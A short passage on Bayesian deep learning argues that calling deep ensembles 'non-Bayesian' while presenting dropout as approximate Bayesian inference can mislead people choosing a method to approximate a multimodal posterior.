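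The label also affects which methods people compare. Müller, Rögelein and Stache call deep ensembles a "non-Bayesian method" in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, but present dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. Someone who wants a posterior and chooses by those labels would pick a single dropout network over an ensemble, although the ensemble is likely to be closer to a posterior with many separate peaks.
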